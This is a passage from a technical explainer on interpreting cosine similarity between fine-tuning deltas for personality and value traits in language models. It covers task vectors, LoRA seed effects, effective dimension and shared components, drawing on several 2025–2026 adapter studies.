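# Interpreting cosine similarity between personality and value fine-tuning deltas

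## Deltas, cosines and the claims made from them

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on a very large body of text, and can then fine-tune the model, adjusting its weights by training it further on narrower material. Fine-tuning can teach a model a task, such as sorting reviews into good and bad, or change its manner. For example, a model fine-tuned on the talk of outgoing people becomes more outgoing in its answers. Several groups have fine-tuned models towards single personality traits, then examined the weights to see whether the changes for different traits resemble one another.

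The usual measure of resemblance between two deltas is cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and depends on the angle between them. Some researchers take a cosine near zero as evidence that two traits are separate inside the model. Others take a positive cosine to suggest that traits overlap, and a few treat a whole table of cosines as a counterpart to the structure of human personality. But the size of a cosine also depends on the number of weights, the random numbers used to start training, and the training recipe the traits shared. These factors are unrelated to personality, and they often affect the cosine more than the trait does.

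### From weights to a single vector

A delta is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights of the model that training started from. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) called this difference a "task vector" in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, and the name is still in use. They wrote it τ = θ_ft − θ_pre, where θ_ft is the fine-tuned weights and θ_pre is the starting weights. Each weight is subtracted from its counterpart, so both models need the same architecture. Adding λτ to the starting weights gives the fine-tuned model when λ = 1 and a weaker version of it when λ is between 0 and 1. A negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction.

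Personality studies usually start from a chat model already trained to follow instructions, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The delta therefore includes only the personality training, not the earlier change from text predictor to assistant.

Weights sit in matrices, several to each layer of the network and hundreds in all. To turn a delta into one vector, researchers subtract matrix from matrix, write out each difference row by row, and join all the rows end to end. A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) becomes (1, 2, 3, 4). The order makes no difference to the result as long as it is the same for every delta. For two such vectors u and v with n entries each,

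cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where the length ‖u‖ is the square root of u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ².

Suppose that a model had only three weights, (0.50, −0.20, 0.10), and that three separate training runs moved it towards traits P, Q and R:

| Trait | Weights after training | Delta | Length of delta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | (0.52, −0.21, 0.12) | (0.02, −0.01, 0.02) | 0.03 |
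| Q | (0.52, −0.18, 0.09) | (0.02, 0.02, −0.01) | 0.03 |
| R | (0.51, −0.22, 0.12) | (0.01, −0.02, 0.02) | 0.03 |

For P and Q, the sum of products is 0.0004 − 0.0002 − 0.0002 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the deltas are orthogonal, even though both runs raised the first weight by the same amount. For P and R, the sum is 0.0008, and the cosine is 0.0008 / 0.0009, or about 0.89. Reversing every sign in P would give a delta whose cosine with P is −1.

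The subtraction is essential because training changes the weights only slightly. Without it, the cosine between the full weights after training on P and on Q is about 0.998.

Doubling a delta leaves all its cosines unchanged, so a cosine doesn't measure how strongly training changed the model. Even a moderate cosine can mean little overlap. At 0.3, the angle between two deltas is about 73 degrees, and the part of the first delta that lies along the second accounts for only 9% of the first's squared length. The cosine is also computed over all the weights at once, so matrices that changed a lot affect it more than matrices that barely changed.

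### LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Many personality deltas therefore come from a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which freezes each original matrix and learns only a restricted addition to it. For a matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns, the addition is

ΔW = s · BA,

where B has d_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and s is a fixed scaling factor. The number r is the rank, and it is small. In the adapters that *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo* (2026), part of an unreviewed working record, documents, r is 64, s is 2 and each adapter changes 248 matrices. A square matrix of 2,560 by 2,560, the width of that model's internal state, has about 6.6 million entries. The two thin factors have 327,680 between them, a twentieth as many. The price is that every row of ΔW has to be a mixture of the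 same 64 rows of A.

In the standard set-up, A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, from the same working record, checked this and found that the two models assigned equal log-probabilities to the replies before the first training step. At first, training can change only B, because the gradient for A has B as a factor and B is still zero. The random values of A, which are set by the initialisation seed, therefore limit the directions the delta can take from the start.

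Only the products BA are comparable between adapters, because different factors can give the same product. For example, at rank 1, if B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 1), the product has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). Reversing every sign in both factors leaves the product unchanged, so the two deltas have a cosine of 1, but the two B factors have a cosine of −1, as do the two A factors. More generally, for any invertible r × r matrix M, the factors BM and M⁻¹A give the same delta as B and A, so one delta has infinitely many pairs of factors. Comparing factors can also overstate similarity. Adapters that start from the same seed have identical A matrices before training, so the cosine between those matrices is 1 before any adapter has learned anything.

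The inner product of two updates B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ can be computed without forming either large product. It equals the sum of the entries of (B₁ᵀB₂) ∘ (A₁A₂ᵀ), where ∘ means entrywise multiplication and both matrices are only r × r. Summing this over all the adapted matrices and multiplying by s² gives the exact inner product of the flattened deltas.

### Traits and values as training targets

Most trait deltas target traits from the Big Five, which psychologists identified by collecting many people's ratings on many adjectives or statements and applying factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind a large table of correlations. The five, often abbreviated OCEAN, are Openness (curiosity and imagination, often called Intellect by researchers who work from adjectives), Conscientiousness (order and reliability), Extraversion (sociability and energy), Agreeableness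 (warmth and cooperation) and Neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress, or Emotional Stability when reversed). Even in people, the five are somewhat correlated. Each is a scale with two ends, so experimenters can train an amplifier, which raises the trait, and a suppressor, which lowers it. The two come from separate training runs, so their deltas need not point in opposite directions.

A value delta is the same kind of object as a personality delta, but its training text pushes the model towards treating something as important, such as security, achievement or the welfare of others. All three appear in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values. Such deltas are still rare. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* mentions 148 additional adapters whose targets came partly from Schwartz's values, but notes that 107 of the 152 candidate words came from a language model's unverified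 knowledge rather than a retrieved source. Claims about the geometry of values rest mostly on analogy with personality.

### Rival readings of a cosine

The reading of a small cosine as independence goes back to 2022, when Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images with text, on eight image-classification tasks, including handwritten digits, traffic signs and satellite photographs. Adding the task vectors of two tasks to the starting model produced a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. They found that vectors from different tasks were typically close to orthogonal, and speculated that this is why they can be added with minimal interference. The intuition is that adding one change does not undo another if the two have no component in common. But a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so orthogonal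 task vectors do not guarantee that the behaviours stay separate.

The opposite reading comes from the same comparison. The largest cosines that Ilharco and colleagues found were between tasks with similar content. One group contained two digit datasets and a traffic sign dataset, where recognising digits also helps, and another contained two satellite datasets. A higher cosine could therefore reflect something the tasks share.

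Researchers have since carried both readings over to personality. *PERSONA* (2026) describes the Big Five traits as approximately orthogonal directions and controls personality by adding and subtracting them. Its vectors come from activations, the temporary values that a network computes while it processes text, so they are not deltas, and the method changes no weights. A near-zero cosine in activation space is no evidence about weight space, even though researchers describe both in terms of vectors and orthogonality.

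"Independent" can also refer to training runs. For persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters*, a set on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the developers trained one neuroticism amplifier four times on identical data, changing only the random seed. The resulting adapters were close to orthogonal, and the developers called them "genuinely independent solutions". That may be a fair description of the runs, but all four amplified the same trait, so the low cosines cannot have come from a difference between traits. Near-orthogonality between extraversion and neuroticism deltas therefore doesn't by itself show that the model keeps those traits apart.

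In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) found cosines above 0.3 among ten trait deltas. They called these high and interpreted them as "substantial parameter redundancy" that may cause interference when several traits are combined in one model. They attribute the overlap to training all ten deltas on dialogue, which they think gave each one common conversational habits along with its trait. A positive cosine by itself is consistent with this explanation, but also with the traits themselves sharing structure.

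The most ambitious claim is about how a whole set of deltas is arranged. *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on different levels of each trait and plotted the deltas in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Low Neuroticism was near high Openness and neutral Extraversion, while high Agreeableness was closer to neutral Neuroticism. The paper interprets these patterns as consistent with known correlations between human traits.

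That inference is weak as it stands. Every point on such a plot has a nearest neighbour, two points can look close on a plane but lie far apart in the full space, and a reader who knows the human literature can find a rationale for many pairings. The arrangement would count as a map of personality only if it matched human data better than arbitrary labels do. Even then, the deltas may simply reproduce the training text, since the people or models that write it already associate traits that go together in humans.

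### Three sets of personality deltas

Three projects have trained deltas for all of the Big Five traits and compared those deltas with one another. One is by Sun and colleagues, and another is *Persona Cartography* (Luke Baines and colleagues, July 2026). The third and largest, also from 2026, has trained adapters for 134 trait words, after an earlier round with 100.

This last project has not been through review. The public material consists of a draft post, *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), and the working record that also contains the 100-trait sweep. The draft is dated 8 September, and some of its results are still marked as pending. No published version seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

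| Project | Starting models | Deltas | Controls and repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 per model | no trait-free delta |
| *Persona Cartography* | six models, 4 to 32 billion weights | 10 per model | one control adapter |
| *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* | Qwen3.5-4B | 134 | two sets of 100 adapters on scrambled data; 40 traits from a second initialisation |
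| *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 100 | five reruns in a new data order; all traits from three initialisations |

Sun and colleagues used Big5-Chat, a dataset of 100,000 dialogues, with 10,000 for each of ten conditions (high and low on each trait). They trained one model per condition by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the replies it is given. They define a personality vector over all the model's parameters and describe no adapter, so these appear to be full fine-tunes. If so, the deltas don't depend on a random matrix A, which makes them a useful contrast to the LoRA work. They scored the resulting personalities with an interview version of the 44-item Big Five Inventory and by counting linguistic features in the models' self-descriptions. They repeated every experiment five times at a fixed sampling temperature, apparently by sampling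 new answers from the same trained models rather than retraining them.

Baines and colleagues trained an amplifier and a suppressor for each trait as LoRA adapters of rank 64. They adapted Open Character Training, which starts with a "constitution", a short first-person description of the desired character. A teacher model uses the constitution to write pairs of replies, one in character and one not. The student then learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. In a second stage, the student trains on texts in which it reflects on itself and talks with itself in character.

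Baines and colleagues had the teacher write both the preferred and the rejected replies, partly because this helped amplifiers and suppressors shift the trait in opposite directions. Some opposition between the two deltas therefore comes from this design and would not arise from simply imitating dialogues, as in Big5-Chat. The control adapter went through the same pipeline, with a constitution that included an instruction not to vary on any of the five traits. They measured behaviour with multiple-choice trait tests, standard capability tests, and a language-model judge calibrated against a human-validated panel.

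The 134-trait project uses a similar method, with single adjectives instead of broad traits. One hundred of its words are the markers that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published in 1992, twenty for each Big Five dimension, covering both ends of the scale. The position of each of their adapters can therefore be tested against the word's known place in the human trait structure. The other 34 words come from a lexicon of 2,818 trait terms, and the team did not use them to define any axis. All 134 adapters trained on the same 445 prompts and started from the same random initialisation. The project's companion site, *Personality in weight space* (2026), uses "stage one" for the preference training and "stage two" for the later training on self-written, in-character transcripts.

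Its controls are the most elaborate of the three. For one set of 100 adapters, the team swapped the preferred and rejected replies in half of each trait's pairs, which destroys any consistent direction in the data but keeps the prompts, replies and training objective the same. For a second set, they left the data intact but attached it to the wrong trait names. They also retrained 40 traits from a second random initialisation to test how much of a delta's direction comes from the starting values of A.

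The earlier sweep used rank-16 adapters and the same 214 prompts in the same order for every trait. The team discarded 16% of the data to keep the prompts identical, because otherwise they could not have separated the effects of different prompts from differences between traits. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* also reports that the team later judged the learning rate to be about ten times higher than current guidance for this kind of training. The two rounds differ in both model and pipeline, so a difference between their cosines can't be attributed to either one alone.

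This project's numbers are important because some of its controls have no equivalent in the other two. However, they come from one team, rely on synthetic training data, and are reported in an unfinished write-up. The adapters are public, so others can recompute the cosines, but no general conclusion should rest on this project alone until an independent group has repeated the measurements with other models and training recipes.

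## Why independently trained deltas are nearly orthogonal

Deltas from separate training runs normally have a cosine close to zero, even when the traits are the same. Random vectors with billions of entries are almost always close to perpendicular. Deltas are less random, so their cosines vary more. With LoRA, the starting values also matter. Adapters that start from different random values of the matrix A have far smaller cosines than adapters that start from the same values, even when the training data are identical.

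### Random directions

If one delta is fixed and the other is drawn at random, with every direction equally likely, their mean cosine is 0 because each direction is as likely as its opposite. We can rotate the axes so that the fixed delta lies along the first axis, which changes no angles. If the random delta has length 1, its cosine with the fixed delta is then its first entry, v₁. The squares of its n entries add up to 1 and all axes are equivalent, so each square averages 1/n. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√n.

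With three weights, the standard deviation of the cosine between two random deltas is 0.58. The cosine of 0.89 between traits P and R in the three-weight example would not be very remarkable, since a random pair has a cosine at least that high about one time in eighteen. With 10,000 weights the standard deviation is 0.01, and with 8 billion it is about 0.00001.

The standard deviation 1/√n, about 0.00001 here, is the wrong baseline for a claim about traits. It is right only if the two deltas are independent and every direction is equally likely, which was never plausible. Both runs start from the same model, usually train on replies in the same language and format, and change some matrices more than others. These facts alone can take a cosine well beyond 0.00001. Almost any real cosine therefore looks highly significant against this baseline. A cosine of 0.001 is about 90 standard deviations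 from zero, but this only rules out independent, uniformly random deltas.

### Effective dimension

A better estimate allows for deltas that vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose that deltas vary around zero, with variance λᵢ along direction i and no dependence between directions. The inner product of two independent deltas u and v is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ. Each product has mean 0 and variance λᵢ², so the inner product has variance Σλᵢ². The squared length of each delta is about Σλᵢ. Dividing the variance by the product of the two squared lengths gives the squared standard deviation of the cosine:

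Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)² = 1 / n_eff.

The quantity n_eff is the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio. It equals n if all n variances are the same, and k if k of them are equal and the rest are zero.

A small number of strong directions is enough to make the effective dimension tiny compared with n. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights, and half of the variance between deltas is spread evenly over 250 directions and the other half over all the rest. Each of the 250 directions then has a 0.002 share of the variance, and their squared shares sum to 250 × 0.002² = 0.001. The squared shares of the billions of other directions add only about 0.00000000003. The effective dimension is therefore about 1/0.001 = 1,000, and the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.03, roughly 2,800 times the value for random directions. Two unrelated deltas could easily have a cosine of 0.03 or 0.05.

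The 134-trait project has measured this quantity. Personality in weight space (*Stage two*) reports participation ratios of 27.6 for stage one (preference training) and 111.9 for stage two (training on self-written transcripts), computed after subtracting the average delta. These ratios cannot exceed 133, because 134 deltas with their average removed span at most 133 directions. The standard deviation of the cosines gives an estimate without that limit. It was 0.167 in stage one and 0.037 in stage two, which correspond to effective dimensions of about 36 and 720.

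Both estimates are affected by any structure among the traits themselves. If training on "warm" and on "kind" produces similar deltas, the effective dimension is lower. So the estimates describe how much cosines vary within this set, not how much they would vary if the deltas had no trait content. The formula also assumes that the deltas average to zero. If they share a component, their cosines vary around a positive number instead of zero.

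LoRA's low rank does not by itself reduce the effective dimension. The cosine between two random rank-1 matrices, each the product of a column and a row, is the cosine between their columns multiplied by the cosine between their rows. Its standard deviation is therefore 1/√d_out × 1/√d_in, the same as for two random full-rank matrices of the same size. Low rank raises typical cosines only if different deltas use the same few directions.

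*Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* proposes stable rank as a measure of effective dimensionality. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix divided by the square of its largest singular value, so it is low when one direction dominates an update. It describes concentration within a single update, not similarity between updates, so two updates with a stable rank of 1 could be identical or orthogonal.

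### How the LoRA seed shrinks a cosine

The shrinkage follows from the form of a LoRA delta, sBA. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix, which has d columns. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to B is sGAᵀ. Suppose that A stays at its starting values while training takes many small steps of size η. B, which starts at zero, then ends at ηsDAᵀ, where D is minus the sum of the gradients G over all the steps, and the delta is

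ΔW = sBA = ηs² · D · AᵀA.

D is roughly the change that training would make if it could adjust every weight freely. The factor AᵀA depends only on the seed. The rows of A are r random vectors in a high-dimensional space, so they are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length. AᵀA is therefore approximately a multiple of a projection P, which keeps whatever lies in the r-dimensional subspace they span and discards the rest. The delta is then approximately DP, up to a constant.

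Projecting a fixed vector onto a random r-dimensional subspace keeps, on average, a fraction r/d of its squared length, so the squared length of DP is about r/d times that of D. Let E be the corresponding unrestricted change for another trait.

If both adapters start from the same seed, the same P applies to both. The inner product of DP and EP is about r/d times the inner product of D and E. The product of the two lengths shrinks by the same r/d, so the factors cancel:

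cos(DP, EP) ≈ cos(D, E).

If the seeds differ, the projections P₁ and P₂ are independent and each contributes a factor of r/d to the inner product, making (r/d)². The lengths still cancel only one of the two factors:

cos(DP₁, EP₂) ≈ (r/d) · cos(D, E).

At rank 64 in a model of width 2,560, r/d is 0.025. If the unrestricted changes for two traits have a cosine of 0.3, their LoRA deltas should have a cosine of about 0.3 when they share a seed and 0.0075 when they do not. Training one trait twice from different seeds should produce deltas with a cosine of only 0.025. The cosine between a LoRA delta and its own unrestricted change D is only √(r/d), or about 0.16.

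The derivation makes several simplifications, so its result should be about the right size but not exact. It holds A fixed and assumes that D is the same in both runs. It uses plain gradient descent, whereas most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient entry by entry. It also uses a single width, although some matrices in a transformer have several times more columns than others and so a smaller r/d.

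### Retraining 40 traits from a second seed

The 134-trait project has tested the prediction. The results are in its working record, the persona-curvature wiki (2026), which Anthropic's model Claude compiled from the project's code, output files and chat transcripts.

The team compared the deltas of 40 retrained traits, which had gone through preference training only, with all 134 originals. According to the persona-curvature wiki's *Full OCT persona replication*, the mean cosine was 0.0181 for the same trait and 0.0018 for traits from different Big Five dimensions. Each retrained delta was closest to the original for the same trait. The lowest same-trait cosine exceeded the highest cosine between different traits by only 0.0001.

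A same-trait cosine of the right size could be luck, but the derivation also implies that every cosine across seeds should be about 0.025 times the cosine between the same two traits within a seed. The team regressed the across-seed cosines on the within-seed ones and found a slope of 0.0265 and a correlation of 0.997. (*Geometry*, the methods page of the companion site Personality in weight space, gives the correlation as 0.995.) The pattern also shows up in averages for different kinds of pair. The across-seed averages in the last two rows below come from the persona-curvature wiki's *Source contradictions*, which lists inconsistencies between the project's files. The files give the same averages but different numbers of pairs behind them.

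| Pair of deltas | Cosine within one seed | Multiplied by 0.025 | Cosine across seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same trait | 1 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| Same Big Five dimension, same end | 0.245 | 0.0061 | 0.0059 |
| Same Big Five dimension, opposite ends | −0.081 | −0.0020 | −0.0027 |

Deltas trained toward opposite ends of a dimension still have a negative cosine, though it is small enough that it would look like zero in most published tables. The sign remains detectable because the shrinkage applies to all pairs alike and the random error in each cosine is much smaller than the cosine itself.

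The same-trait value is below 0.025, although the slope is not. This is probably because a delta's within-seed cosine with itself is 1 by definition, a value that includes anything peculiar to a single run. Dividing 0.0181 by 0.0265 gives 0.68, which suggests that about two-thirds of a delta's squared length comes from what a second run would also learn.

The same-trait cosine across seeds was 0.018, far below the threshold of 0.245 that the team had registered before the test. The team later withdrew that threshold because it was the typical cosine within one seed between traits at the same end of the same dimension, which isn't comparable with a cosine across seeds. Across seeds, 0.245 corresponds to about 0.006, and the measured cosine is three times that.

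*The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, the project's earlier round on a smaller model, found the same pattern. It trained all 100 traits from three initialisations. Between any two initialisations, the cosine averaged 0.012 to 0.013 for the same trait and about 0.0016 for different traits. The three initialisations' similarity matrices still correlated at 0.996 to 0.997, and shuffling the trait labels brought the correlation to about zero. The leading principal components also explained almost the same shares of the variance each time, with the largest explaining 22.4%, 23.0% and 22.7%.

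In both rounds, then, changing the seed almost completely changed the direction of each delta and left the arrangement of the set nearly untouched.

### Cosines larger than r/d

In the sweep on Qwen2.5-3B, the adapters had rank 16 and the model has a width of 2,048, so r/d is about 0.008. The measured cosine was 0.013. The discrepancy has been larger elsewhere.

| Adapters | r/d | Same-trait cosine across seeds | Ratio |
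| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B, stage one, 40 traits | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 100 traits | 0.008 | 0.013 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, stage two, 15 traits | 0.025 | 0.067 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one neuroticism amplifier, four seeds | 0.001 | 0.12 | about 120 |

For stage two, the team reran the whole pipeline for 15 traits with a second seed. Each new stage-two delta was closest to the original for its own trait, but the cosines were larger than the derivation allows, and the project's pages give different slopes. The persona-curvature wiki's *Weight-space geometry* gives 0.116, which is 4.6 times r/d, and describes it as unexplained. The replication page gives 0.0321, which looks close to r/d.

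The two slopes probably differ because they use different baselines. The replication page covers merged personas, the released adapters that combine stage one with a quarter of stage two, and its regressions used the merged personas' cosines as the baseline. By the project's figures, these cosines vary about 2.7 times as widely as stage two's own, and the two sets correlate at 0.83. A slope of 0.116 against stage two's own cosines would therefore become about 0.036 against the merged ones, close to the published 0.0321. The project has not confirmed this explanation, but if it is right, 0.116 is the better number to compare with r/d. A cruder check gives a similar value. Stage-two deltas for different traits had a mean cosine of 0.145 within a seed and 0.014 across seeds, a ratio of about 0.10.

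*Structure of the stage-two adapter space*, in the persona-curvature wiki, attributes the excess to stage two's large shared component, but that can't fully explain it. If A stayed fixed, changing the seed would shrink the shared component like everything else, from 0.145 to about 0.004 rather than 0.014.

A more plausible cause is that A moved. It drifted by about 1.5% of its length in stage one and about 10% in stage two. An older project page gives 4.5% for stage one, possibly for a different run. A consists of 64 directions of roughly equal size, each about an eighth as long as the whole, so a 10% drift concentrated in one direction would be about 80% of that direction's original length. Two runs could therefore both turn part of A towards the same useful input, and their deltas would then have more in common than two random subspaces allow.

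The persona-curvature wiki's *Stage-two geometry* reports an overlap of 0.022 between the row spaces of A for the two seeds. That is about what two random subspaces would have, which appears to count against this explanation. But if the figure averages over all 64 directions equally, it could easily miss a change in one or two directions that B relies on heavily. Repeating stage two with A frozen would show whether movement in A is the cause. If it is, the same-trait cosine should fall to about 0.025 or a little less.

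The merged personas don't test the rule independently. A merged adapter is the sum of two orthogonal parts of equal length, each with its own random A of rank 64, so the derivation predicts 0.025 for it. The wiki instead uses the merged adapter's rank of 128 and gives r/d as 128/2,560 = 0.05. The measured slope was 0.0389. A merged adapter's same-trait cosine across seeds should be the average of the cosines for the two stages. The average of 0.0181 and 0.0672 is 0.0427, and the measured value was 0.0428.

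The Llama adapters in the last row are the neuroticism amplifiers from persona-shattering-lasr. They have rank 4 in a model of width 4,096, and the developers trained them for three epochs on 450 examples at a learning rate of 0.0002, four times that of the Qwen2.5-3B sweep. The mean cosine over the six pairs of seeds was about 0.12. If A was random and fixed, chance can't explain a cosine this high, because the best-matched directions in two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.05, and deltas that stay within those subspaces can't exceed it.

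The model card doesn't specify whether the seed controlled the starting values of A, the order of the data or both. If all four runs had started from the same A, their cosines should have been much higher than 0.12, as they are when only the data order changes. More likely, the starting values differed and A then moved a long way. High learning rates would make such movement more likely, and the Qwen2.5-3B sweep, which also exceeded r/d, used a learning rate that its team later judged too high. This explanation is a guess, because there are so few cases and they also differ in rank, data and training objective. For now, r/d is a reasonable estimate for adapters whose A has barely moved, but it may be far too low for others.

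### What a cosine near zero leaves open

Near-orthogonality doesn't show that two traits are independent or that training found nothing. When deltas are trained from different seeds, their cosine should be compared with the cosine between two deltas for the same trait, not with 1. In the 40-trait test, this same-trait cosine was 0.018, and traits at the same end of the same Big Five dimension reached 0.006, a third of it. Someone who saw only the 0.006 would probably have concluded that those traits had nothing in common.

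Much smaller cosines can also contain information about a trait. In the 134-trait project, stage one and stage two used different random values of A. The cosine between the two deltas for the same trait averaged 0.00017, compared with 0.00002 for different traits. Yet for 42 of the 134 traits, the stage-one delta was nearer to the stage-two delta for the same trait than to any other stage-two delta. Chance would produce about one such match.

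The different values of A don't fully explain why that cosine is so small. Dividing 0.00017 by the shrinkage factor of 0.025 gives only about 0.007, so the two kinds of training probably also changed the weights in different ways. Even so, both kinds changed the model's activations in similar directions, with a same-trait cosine of 0.53.

Adapters trained from different seeds shouldn't be treated as interchangeable. *SeedLoRA* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA models trained on the same task from different seeds often have complementary strengths. The merged models outperformed both the individual adapters and existing merging methods in mathematical reasoning, code generation and general instruction tuning. This fits the derivation, in which each seed captures a different small part of the unrestricted change, although the finding concerns performance and doesn't test the geometry.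 Seeds could affect personality adapters differently.

Developers can also avoid the problem by starting all their adapters from the same point. *Seeded LoRA*, a separate method despite the similar name, begins every fine-tuning run from one generic adapter, which keeps the later adapters in the same optimisation space. Developers can then merge them without further training, and the method outperformed ordinary LoRA and a mixture-of-experts version by an average of 7 percentage points across 16 tasks. A common start also helps when comparing cosines, as the single initialisation did for the 134 trait adapters. Every delta shares the same random subspace, so differences between subspaces no longer hide the similarities.

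Full fine-tuning is the case r = d, where the shrinkage disappears, and two runs from the same base differ only in things like data order, dropout and small numerical variations in the hardware. Sun and colleagues found cosines above 0.3 between their trait deltas, which apparently came from full fine-tunes, so these cosines are on a different scale from those between LoRA adapters with different seeds. They don't appear to have trained any trait twice, so there is no same-trait cosine to compare with their 0.3. Retraining even one or two of their ten conditions with the data in a new order would provide one.

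## Why deltas trained by one recipe resemble each other

A clearly positive cosine is as hard to interpret as one near zero. The deltas in a set usually come from one recipe, with the same kind of data, the same format and the same training objective. Some of the changes this training makes are unrelated to the trait and appear in every delta. These shared changes raise all the cosines in the set, including those between opposite traits.

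### A common part and a trait part

Suppose that every delta is the sum of a common part c, which is the same for all traits, and a trait part tᵢ:

dᵢ = c + tᵢ.

Suppose also that the trait parts are equally long and orthogonal to c and to one another, so that the traits have nothing in common. The inner product of two deltas is then ‖c‖², because every other product is zero. The squared length of each delta is ‖c‖² + ‖t‖², so

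cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = ‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖t‖²) = s,

where s is the common part's share of the squared length. If the trait parts are orthogonal only on average, s is the expected cosine. A common part with a quarter of the squared length therefore gives unrelated traits a cosine of about 0.25.

If the trait parts of two deltas have a cosine of q with each other, the cosine between the deltas is s + (1 − s)q. With s = 0.3, trait parts with a cosine of −0.4 still give deltas with a cosine of 0.02. Two deltas can therefore have a positive cosine even when their trait parts partly oppose each other.

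The second-stage adapters of the 134-trait project fit the formula, though the match is mostly arithmetic. *Personality in weight space* reports that the deltas have a mean cosine of 0.145 and that 15.1% of their squared length lies along the direction of their average. For n deltas of equal length, that share equals 1/n + (1 − 1/n) times the mean cosine, which here gives 15.1%.

The deltas share the common part evenly, which is stronger evidence that it is a single direction. Their cosines with the average direction have a mean of 0.389 and a standard deviation of only 0.031. In stage one, the average direction accounts for 7.9% of the squared length, and the cosines have a mean of 0.281 and a standard deviation of 0.126, so some traits' deltas align with it much more than others.

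The 1/n term matters in small sets. Ten mutually orthogonal deltas have 10% of their squared length along their average, even though they have no direction in common. When the project reran 15 traits with a second seed, this share was 20.2% for the original deltas and 20.0% for the new ones. Both shares are higher than 15.1%, but they correspond to mean cosines of 0.145 and 0.143. The mean cosine is the better estimate of s.

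A shared component can also be small and still account for most of the similarity between deltas. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared 150 LoRA adapters, each trained on a different document. The mean cosine over 11,175 pairs was 0.0066, with a standard deviation of 0.0012, and even the lowest cosine was 192 standard deviations above the mean for random updates. The similarity of the documents explained only about 1.5% of the variance in a related measure, the overlap between the adapters' subspaces.

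### What the second-stage adapters share

The project tested what the shared direction does by adding it to the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B at several strengths and collecting answers to 24 prompts. The control was a mix of the same 134 deltas with half the signs reversed, which nearly cancels the shared component. The table gives some of the results from the persona-curvature wiki's *What the stage-two shared direction does*.

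| | Direction subtracted (−4) | Unmodified model | Direction added (+4) | Control added (+4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-person pronouns per 1,000 words | 21.8 | 36.1 | 47.2 | 41.7 |
| Second-person pronouns per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 18.8 |
| Answers with markdown formatting | 100% | 96% | 46% | 96% |
| Answers in character | 0% | 0% | 46% | 0% |

The unmodified model gives formatted advice addressed to "you". With the direction added, it writes in the first person, as someone in the situation. When asked about breaking a promise to help a friend move, the unmodified model begins by calling the problem "a classic social dilemma", while the steered model begins with "a sharp tug in my chest".

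The pronoun counts alone are weak evidence, because three runs of the unmodified model ranged from 36.1 to 42.8 first-person pronouns. The changes in formatting and in-character answers are much larger, but they appear only at high strength. According to Personality in weight space, which corrects an earlier error in the units, a strength of +4 is about five times the amount in a released persona. At +1, which is slightly more than a released persona contains, none of the answers were in character.

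The shared direction also adds little to the trait itself. In the project's tests on 15 traits, stage one alone moved a judge's score for the adapter's own Big Five dimension by 22.3 points, and the full persona moved it by 30.3. Stage one plus the shared direction, at 1.28 times the amount in a persona, moved it by 24.5, not significantly more than stage one alone. Most of stage two's extra effect therefore seems to come from the part that differs between traits.

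Stage one also has a shared direction, which changes the text in much the same way. But the two directions have a cosine of zero because the stages started from different random values of A. According to the wiki, this behaviour is similar to that of the axis in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default assistant persona in activation space.

A set's average could still contain trait content, for instance if most of its traits were pleasant. The project therefore ran stage two five more times with a constitution for a helpful, honest assistant that had no distinctive personality. These neutral deltas had a mean cosine of 0.118 with the trait deltas, which is 81% of the 0.145 between the trait deltas, so most of the resemblance arises without any target trait.

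The neutral adapters' deltas had a cosine of 0.304 with the average direction, or 78% of the trait deltas' 0.389. The 81% is the fairer figure, because each trait delta is part of the average, which slightly inflates its cosine. One remaining difference between the runs is that the neutral adapters were trained on the plain model, whereas each trait adapter was trained on a model that had already been through stage one.

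### Ten deltas with cosines above 0.3

Sun and colleagues examined the cosines between their deltas because combining traits had worked less well than adding one at a time. The correlation between a delta's scaling factor and the personality score was above 0.9 when the delta was used alone, but averaged about 0.58 when five were merged. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found cosines above 0.3 across all ten deltas, even between the high and low versions of the same trait.

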